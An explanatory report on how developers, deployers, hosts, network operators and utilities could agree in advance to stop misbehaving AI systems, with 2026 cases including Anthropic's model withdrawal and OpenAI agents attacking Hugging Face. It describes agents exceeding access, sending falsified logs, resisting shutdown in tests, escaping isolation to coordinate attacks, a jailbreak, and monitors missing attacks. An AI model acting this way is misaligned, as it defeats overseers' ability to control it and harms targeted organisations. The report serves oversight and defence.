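# Credible advance agreements to shut down misbehaving AI systems

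## What the parties would agree to, and who they are

A shared stop procedure is a plan that several organisations agree on in advance for restricting or halting an AI system that misbehaves. An organisation that uses an AI system may need help to stop it, because it often does not control everything that keeps the system running. Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book lorries and pay hauliers, and the agent starts logging in to the hauliers' own computers without permission and altering their prices. The model behind the agent belongs to a second firm, runs on a third firm's servers, and reached the freight company through a fourth firm's online marketplace.

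A model is a trained program that produces text or other output. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware has roughly all they need to run the model. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and so determines what it can do, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains.

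The freight company is the deployer, because it put the agent to work and is responsible for operating it. The firm that trained the model is the developer. The host is the company whose computers run the model. Here it is a cloud provider, and in other cases it is a data-centre operator. The marketplace is a distributor, a platform through which others obtain a model as a hosted service or as files to download. Some developers let anyone download their model files. Such a model has open weights, and its developer can no longer switch it off for everyone.

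The freight company can revoke the agent's passwords, the developer may be able to block the account, and the host can stop the server. The distributor can withdraw the listing, which keeps out new customers but doesn't affect the agent already running. A control point is a place where someone can restrict or halt a running system.

A third party is any organisation that can help stop the misbehaving system but doesn't operate it. The developer is a third party in the freight case because somebody else runs its model. In July 2026, OpenAI was both developer and operator when its agents got out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. A stop procedure has to cover such test runs as well as commercial service. Governments can be third parties too, as the United States was when its Commerce Secretary wrote to the developer Anthropic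 on 12 June 2026, at the start of what War on the Rocks calls "an unprecedented shutdown".

### Five things to settle in advance

The agreement has to name its participants, and some are easy to overlook. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, point out that a partner company may hold its own copy of the weights, and that whoever supplies the computing power may have leverage over monitoring and shutdown. They recommend that developers require such partners to comply with the developer's decisions to restrict a model. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, written for a research centre at Georgetown University (CSET), use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism, whether or not that is the developer.

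The parties would also agree on a trigger, the evidence or event that obliges or permits a party to act. For the freight company, it might be a haulier's complaint or a burst of failed logins. O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a graver danger, in which the developer calls an emergency meeting if there is clear evidence that someone is using a model to design a new pathogen. The developer then keeps full access only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

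Each party also needs a task. The same paper sorts the available tools into five kinds: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone can call the model, removal of features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Only the developer can make some of the finer adjustments. A cloud provider may be able to take the model out of use altogether if its contracts and technical permissions allow it. An escalation ladder orders these responses from the narrowest to the most disruptive.

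Somebody must also have the authority to start a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that intercepts requests meant for other copies of itself to get more computing power. The security team finishes its analysis at five in the morning. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the company's playbook and orders an emergency shutdown without asking anyone. That works inside one company, but the freight case involves four, and the person on duty at each may reasonably think the decision belongs to one of the other companies. O'Brien and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to divide the authority, even within a single developer.

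Finally, the parties would need to agree on when service may resume. Without a rule, the host might restart a server while the developer is still looking for the fault. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to meet an extremely high bar before they restore a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, ideally with outside auditors taking part in the testing. They also note that ordinary service contracts often promise a minimum uptime. Unless the contract makes an exception for emergencies, a company could be under pressure to restore a model it still thinks is dangerous.

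### Three things it is easily confused with

A developer's policy for its own models binds only the developer. Even if the policy is good and the developer follows it fully, it doesn't commit the freight company's host to anything.

A pause in developing new models acts at a different stage from a shutdown. One developer, or several in coordination, could pause development while the freight company's agent kept running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, separates measures on training from measures on inference, which is the running of a trained model. Once a dangerous system exists, restrictions on training become less relevant. The paper deals mainly with halts that are not emergencies and covers emergency shutdown in an appendix.

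The third source of confusion is the term "kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues use it for a device, defining kill switches as systems that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. The same article notes that when AI is built into business software, either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim the right to shut it down. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

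There is also probably more than one switch. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports an interview in which Helen Toner, who directs CSET, said that emergency overrides can sit at different layers, each good against some problems, and that some AI systems run on computers outside American jurisdiction. Feldgoise and colleagues write that anyone giving a shutdown order would have to find out where the incident comes from, which is the least disruptive mechanism that would halt it, who owns that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Owning a switch doesn't answer these questions, but a stop procedure could settle most of them beforehand.

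### Loss of control

Misbehaviour ranges from an agent that overspends its budget to one that nobody can stop. The extreme end is usually called "loss of control", a term with no fixed meaning. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

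The International AI Safety Report of 2026 has a stricter definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Under this definition, the system must be outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher chose it to confine his subject to catastrophes, and he acknowledges that other writers use broader definitions. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds the term in a California statute, a US Senate bill, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some companies' safety policies, but says that decision-makers have no shared, actionable understanding of what it means.

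The choice of definition matters for a stop procedure because the definition can become the trigger. The freight company's agent has escaped oversight, but someone can still revoke its passwords, so it does not meet the strict test. It would meet RAND's definition only if the damage could become catastrophic. An agreement that waited for the strict test to be met would forbid action during the hours when the agent was still easy to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also gives reason to act earlier. It grades severity up to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work, and expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once. The first part of RAND's wording, a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI system, is a more useful basis for a trigger. It should not be the only trigger, though, because a shared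 procedure may also be worth using for less serious problems.

### From one company's toolkit to joint emergency plans

In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that testing before release would miss some dangers and that developers needed contingency plans for models already in use. Nearly all of their paper concerns what a developer can do with a model it still controls. They say most of the tools it describes are unenforceable once the model's weights are public.

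The paper's appendix goes further and calls on developers, regulators and computing providers to write a "shared playbook". For each kind of incident, it would set out the parties' sources of information, available measures, responsibilities and liability, when they must inform one another, and how they will decide. This covers most of a shared stop procedure except the triggers and the return to service, which the paper elsewhere treats as matters for the developer.

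At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, reported that the pledge was not legally binding, did not define the thresholds and did not apply to companies that had not joined. The headline also shows how loosely people used the term "kill switch", since the companies had agreed to limit which models they developed and deployed, not to build a way to stop a running one.

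Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of such promises that September in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary until it does. His example is a model whose guidance would give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

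Part of the commitment's appeal was political, because people could sign it whether they expected the dangerous capability within a year or two or thought it would never come. For those who thought it would never come, signing would mean little more than running tests. Karnofsky found content of this kind in the 2024 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Google had not yet specified which protections went with which capability.

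These if-then commitments depend on a fact about a model, which its developer can usually test for before release. A stop procedure responds to something happening now, perhaps on another company's machines, and the firm that has to act may never have tested the model. So an if-then commitment, even if it works perfectly, may not give the freight company anyone to call.

Early work on emergency planning focused on government. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a July 2024 paper, examined how the US federal government could detect and prepare for AI threats to national security, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. In RAND's July 2025 report, Somani and colleagues also covered developers and outside evaluators, and found mostly gaps. Governments and companies had no common framework for analysing loss of control. Detection depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with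 little independent checking, and models may behave differently when they are being tested. Companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might also fail if a system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, that governments consider requiring incident reports, and that developers, government departments and the state-backed AI safety institutes coordinate across sectors and borders. These are sensible preparations, but they do not yet amount to an agreement in which a named host commits to act if a specified event occurs.

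More plans followed within months, including Apollo Research's playbook, whose measures included emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper of November 2025, described the worst cases as causing at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. When Gruetzemacher surveyed the field in May 2026, he found that the most relevant work had all appeared within the previous year. His framework aims to contain a runaway system by targeting what it depends on, including data centres, networks and electricity. If he is right, the parties to a stop procedure for severe cases include network operators and power companies, few of which consider themselves part of the AI industry.

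On 18 November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain its system, and that large developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). These recommendations are not law. The same day, two US senators wrote that the country could not "rely on individual companies" for a problem that spans the digital economy (bdnews24, *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues had complained in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

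### Would they do it?

Suppose the freight company and its three suppliers had signed a plan with all five parts, in which the host promised to stop the server within minutes of a valid warning. Stopping it may also cut off other customers, some of whom will demand refunds, and the warning may turn out to be false. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep even when keeping it is against the promiser's interests. Parties can sometimes strengthen one with a commitment device, an arrangement that gives the promiser a reason not to break the promise or makes breaking it impossible, such as a penalty, a deposit or an automatic control. One question is whether each party, considered individually, would keep its promise.

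The other concerns whether its promise to stop a system has value alone, or only when others have promised too. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that a cautious firm which withdraws a model bears the cost while less cautious competitors pick up the business, and that this could make any one firm less willing to act. The same worry applies along the chain of suppliers. If the freight company's agent can be running again on another host by the next morning, the first host has angered its customers for very little benefit. This would be a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the least reliable participant. The host might then offer only a conditional commitment, promising to act only if named others have promised the same. But if no other host has the model, stopping one server ends the incident, whatever the others have signed.

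## Where a running AI system can be stopped

The freight company's agent needs passwords, a model, a server, a network connection and electricity to keep working. Removing any one of them would hamper it, but different companies control them, and some are hard to remove without stopping many other things. Feldgoise and colleagues group the options into "intervention levels", which run from chips and buildings up to the software and communications through which a system acts. At each level, at least one owner can carry out a stop, which can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

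The right level to intervene at depends on the incident. Someone misusing a commercial model is fairly easy to shut out, for example by blocking the address they connect from or restricting their access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped a test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once and more coordination among the owners. Broader actions also affect more bystanders, which is the main reason not to start with the broadest one.

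### Accounts and the developer's service

The deployer controls the accounts it gave the agent, and each outside service controls the agent's account there. The freight company can revoke the agent's access to the company's own payment system, and each haulier can lock the agent out of the haulier's computers. Some commercial products can cut off access at several levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, everything under a company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft, which sells the product, says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

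Revoking access narrowly harms almost nobody, whereas suspending the whole company account could stop the freight company from booking lorries at all. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure, so halting them all to stop one would do more damage than the incident. The executive wants companies to know exactly which credentials and network paths an agent can reach, so that they can revoke its access to one system and leave the rest alone. This seems right for most incidents, but companies can only revoke credentials they know about, and revoking them leaves the model itself running.

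If an agent calls the model through the developer's own service, the developer can block the customer running the agent, switch off a feature or withdraw the model from everyone. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would shut the agent down by disabling or throttling technical processes, with no physical switch involved, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Withdrawing a model from everyone is a very broad way to stop it, and can cut off users who have nothing to do with the misbehaviour. In June 2026, after the US government intervened, two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Some of the people who lose access in such a case may run essential services. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American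 critical infrastructure faster than anyone is putting safeguards in place.

The developer may also be the quickest to act when a system runs on its own machines. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system. An automated monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI claims this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, Axios reports. But the rule covers only what OpenAI can see and pause. Jefferson Public Radio reported that California's panel wants developers to demonstrate an emergency shutdown. That demonstration would presumably have the same limit, showing that a developer can close its own service but little about copies running elsewhere.

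### Servers, listings and network links

The host can stop the freight company's server without help from the developer or the deployer. It can shut down one rented machine, or it can suspend everything the customer runs, which might also halt the work of the freight company's accounts department. A host could also stop every copy of the model on its computers, but this would cut off all its other customers who use that model. In each case, copies on other hosts' computers would keep running. Many sites could host a model because running one takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that there are more of these sites than there are places equipped to train such a model, and that they are smaller and harder to spot.

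Distributors have the least control over a system already in use. They can hide one version of a model or take down everything a publisher has uploaded, but neither step recalls a copy that someone has already downloaded. That copy can run without contacting the distributor again, and the distributor can't delete it from someone else's computer. A marketplace that also runs the model as a hosted service is an exception, because it can stop the copies on its own servers. A mistaken delisting mostly hurts ordinary users, such as a business whose software downloads the files again whenever it sets up a new machine.

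Network companies can isolate a system without touching the computer it runs on. A narrow block covers one address, which several customers may share, while a broad one cuts off everyone in a facility. The model keeps running behind the block, but the agent can no longer reach the hauliers unless somebody has overlooked another route. National blocks have the same weakness on a larger scale. TechRadar reports that the British government rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment, arguing that blocking access to models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

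### The building and its electricity

A data-centre operator can switch off a single rack of machines or the entire site. In a shared building, switching off the entire site also shuts down tenants who have no connection to the agent. Unlike the electricity company, the operator can also switch off the backup batteries and generators.

At 7:56 in the morning on 22 July 2026, a high-voltage line failed in Virginia, and data centres across the area reacted to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid and switching to backup power. This removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4 per cent of the regional grid's total. The grid's operator, PJM, called it the largest such event in its history and counted two earlier ones of about 1,500 megawatts each, in July 2024 and February 2025. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports the preliminary finding that the data centres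 returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Power Magazine, 2026), written by an Amazon Web Services engineer in a personal capacity, describes how a data centre responds to a grid disturbance. A switch operates within a fraction of an alternating-current cycle, batteries take over, generators get a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Backup power can last well beyond half an hour. In the 2024 event, most of the missing demand, roughly 1,260 megawatts, stayed off the grid for hours. The engineer cites an investigation that blamed protective equipment in the data centres, which typically keeps a site on backup after repeated disturbances until someone reconnects it by hand.

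Nobody was trying to stop an AI system on any of these occasions, but a utility that cut the supply to a data centre would probably set off the same sequence. The machines would keep running until the generators ran out of fuel or somebody, most obviously the operator, turned the generators off. Cutting the supply is hardly necessary if the operator is willing to help, and without that help it limits how long the system can run but can't stop it promptly.

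Cutting power to a whole district rather than one building could black out homes and hospitals, and the sudden loss of a very large user disturbs the grid for everyone else. In the July event, the first group of data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing about 1,100 megawatts to disconnect too. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. A planned disconnection of one site should be easier to manage because the operators would know it was coming.

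### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues order the responses and explain why each might fail. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. The actors they list include transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and colocation operators, which run buildings where other companies install or lease machines.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
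|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
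| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

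The ladder omits distributors, and its order isn't strictly from narrow to broad. Compelled network action is two rungs further along than shutting down a model, yet blocking one internet address may inconvenience a handful of people, while shutting down a popular model affects all its users. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish surgical from blunt actions at the same level, which helps correct for this. The ladder is a better guide to whose help the authorities would need next if the previous party failed them.

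Some evidence suggests that the early responses are unreliable. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its Claude Opus 4.6 risk report against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Axios, 20 attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight attacks were detected in all ten. Colgan and colleagues say that agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

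They see four ways in which every measure short of cutting the power could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The system may have turned its own credentials and monitoring against the people running it. Or people may take too long to agree that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order the shutdown, so their probabilities should not be multiplied as if they were independent. In tests, some AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down. An external stop that doesn't rely on the system's cooperation or on what it reports about itself is therefore more valuable than its place on the ladder might suggest.

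An advance agreement most directly addresses slow decisions, since the parties can settle beforehand what counts as out of control. It might also help when a developer is unwilling to shut down its system, but it can't give a developer technical control it never had.

### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate that lack of control with an invented case. A developer licenses a closed model, one whose weights it doesn't publish, for private use. A mid-sized firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. The developer could perhaps end the licence, but the agent would keep running.

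Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing arrangements, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, and it begins extracting payments presented as consulting fees. The firm is best placed to intervene at this stage, but it doesn't know that it should because the agent sends it falsified logs. A hospital that spotted the intrusion could close its own accounts to the agent, but this would protect only that hospital, and the agent would keep running. The hospital also might not know which company to ring.

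If someone works out where the agent is running, the firm can revoke the credentials it knows about and try to stop its own software. If that fails, the data-centre operator matters most, because it can switch off the machines whatever has happened to the firm's accounts. But it may hesitate to do that to a paying customer on a stranger's word. Authorities could seek a court order, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Without the operator's help, several network companies would have to cut every connection out of the building to isolate the agent. The utility could cut the power, but the machines would keep running on backup generators until the fuel ran out.

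In this case, a promise from the data-centre operator would be more useful than one from the developer, even though the best-known public pledges come from developers. The developer's chance to help came much earlier, when it wrote the licence.

The case assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to such agents, and they acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

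### Closed models and downloaded weights

The number of parties needed to stop a model depends largely on who holds its weights. If a closed model runs only on its developer's service and nobody has stolen a copy, the developer can stop every use of it without promises from a host or distributor, though if the developer rents its servers, the host's promise is a useful backup. Stopping the model does not reverse payments already sent, and someone could connect the freight company's harness to a different model and start again, so the parties should probably agree to stop the agent's accounts as well as its model.

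When a developer licenses a closed model to several hosts, it at least knows which hosts to contact. Its contracts may entitle it to have the model withdrawn, but each host has to carry this out, so the weakest-link problem arises if the agent can move between hosts. Private deployments are even harder to stop, as the leased-machine case shows, because a licence to run the model may leave the developer no way to interrupt it.

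Once people have downloaded open weights, nobody has a full list of the copies, and the developer can do little more than publish a warning or a safer version. If a small model runs on somebody's own computer, that person may be the only one who can stop it.

A large model is different because it needs a lot of hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing a model's weights isn't the same as spreading its capability on a large scale. Running many copies takes specialised chips, typically in centralised clusters that cost more than most people and organisations can afford. A criminal who wanted thousands of copies of an agent working at once would probably have to rent the machines, and the host could switch them off. Hosts could therefore help stop open models even where the developer can't. They will be less able to do so as models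 become cheaper to run, and they can't stop an agent that does serious damage from one good desktop computer.

### Finding the hardware

Stopping a running AI system also requires finding the machines it runs on, which the emergency appendix of *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats as a separate task. In the optimistic scenario, investigators trace the system to a few data centres, perhaps through its internet address, and have them switched off. In the pessimistic scenario, many copies are running on personal computers or across a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and tracking them down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". For that situation, the paper suggests research into options that include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, though it is unclear whether even this would work.

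Limiting the spread beforehand would be better. The appendix suggests that cloud providers, online financial services and freelance-work platforms could check customers' identities more strictly, making it harder for a runaway system to rent computers or earn money. It also proposes fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which wouldn't stop the AI system but could keep its effects from cascading.

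The main text grades how ready the tools for controlling hardware are. It gives a high grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting work at the level of the data centre. A high grade means that there is no technological hurdle, not that anyone is using the tool. It gives a low grade to chips that report their own location, chips that enforce limits on their use, software controls on computing and restrictions on consumer hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips. A shared stop procedure today would therefore have to rely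 mainly on companies that know what is in their buildings.

Decentralised computing could make AI systems harder to stop. By 2025, several start-ups had trained models with around 10 billion weights on chips in different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Kryś and colleagues describe designs in which the machines coordinate directly with one another and reorganise if one drops out, so switching off a single contributor achieves little. No training system was fully decentralised when they wrote, and the models scored worse than conventional ones of similar size. Running a model is also a different task from training one, though developers were working on decentralised versions of both. They warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have no obvious point at which to intervene. The hosts would be a changing group of volunteers, and it is hard to see how anyone could name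 them as parties to a stop procedure or get a promise from them.

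## How two AI systems were stopped in 2026

In the two most prominent stops of 2026, each developer could switch off its own system, so nobody had to search for hidden machines. Both stops were delayed for other reasons. In June, Anthropic and the US government spent most of a day disagreeing over whether two of the company's models needed to be taken offline at all. In July, Hugging Face fought off an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that the agents were its own.

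### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come down

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection.

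Amazon was a leading investor in Anthropic and offered Fable 5 to customers through its cloud service. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon researchers stress-testing the new model that week found a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that got around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

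Amazon raised this with the government on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Nolan (2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally spoke to senior officials about it. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not describe. The deadline passed with the models still running. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

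Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that the 90-minute deadline came in the written order, but Axios reports that it came in the earlier call. The difference affects how to explain why Anthropic acted. If Axios is right, the company turned down a request and let an informal deadline pass, then complied within five hours of receiving a legal order.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Non-compliance would bring criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check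 users' nationality in real time. The company therefore withdrew both models from everyone, while keeping its other models available.

This stop was much broader than the government had ordered. Anthropic could switch a model off for one customer or for all of them, but it had no tool for switching it off only for foreigners. If the government and Anthropic had rehearsed such an order, they would probably have discovered this quickly and could then have chosen a restriction that Anthropic was able to apply.

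### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the government's side the next day. He said officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and alleged that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. There may have been a second reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

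In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, hardly any developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent, fair process "grounded in technical facts".

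Anthropic's argument about the jailbreak was probably the stronger one. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one piece of exploit code, including several of its own older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though it had an obvious interest in that result. Anthropic had also shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask. The only public basis for the suspicion about Chinese access is one unnamed source, but if it was correct, some restriction on Mythos might have made sense even if the jailbreak was trivial.

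Neither side could appeal to a standard that both had accepted beforehand. Anthropic later acknowledged that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Nobody had settled who in government should weigh the evidence, either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review. Perez points out that an executive order on advanced AI, issued only ten days before the letter, gave nobody the power to halt a model already in use.

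Amazon's conduct complicates the idea that hosts will simply act on what they see. It could presumably have stopped offering Fable 5 on its own cloud, but customers could still have used the model through Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Amazon would have lost business without removing the danger it claimed to have found. Going to the government was its only option that could affect every copy at once. Doing so also hurt a company in which Amazon had invested heavily, which is some reason to think the warning was sincere, but not that the danger was serious.

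### The staged return

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, but kept Fable 5 restricted (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

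A new classifier made the return possible. Anthropic, working with the government, trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they found both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, it is less clear why users had to wait for the second. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

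No statute required these steps, as Perez notes, and the parties had to work them out while customers waited. The list of approved organisations could have existed on 12 June, because Mythos 5 had gone only to a small set of partners whom Anthropic knew by name and who used it to defend software. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a list before the launch, these partners might have kept their access throughout.

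The hosts complicated both the withdrawal and the return of the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to confirm whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models through managed services or secondary platforms. The firm gave this advice as a precaution and did not report that any provider was doing so. Still, it evidently didn't think customers could assume that a developer's announcement had taken effect on every route to the model. When access began to return on 1 July, customers who bought it through a cloud company had to wait longer than those who bought it from Anthropic.

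The episode is limited evidence about stopping AI systems. The government feared that people would misuse the models or already had. The models did not resist, and Anthropic controlled them throughout. The episode therefore shows that a large developer under threat of prosecution can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, but not whether it could stop an agent that was trying to keep running.

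### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were a harder case because they were already doing damage and because Hugging Face, which they attacked, didn't know whose they were. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were likely responsible and moved to contain them. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

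Hugging Face could not reach the agents, which were part of a test at another company. Like Colgan and colleagues' invented hospital, it could only defend its own systems. In a passage that Perez quotes, OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face's "security team and agents detected and stopped the activity". Hugging Face defended itself well, but it is a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools, and a regional haulier would probably do worse.

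Investigators from METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. A narrow response such as blocking one account may achieve little against a group like this, and only the operator can stop the whole attack.

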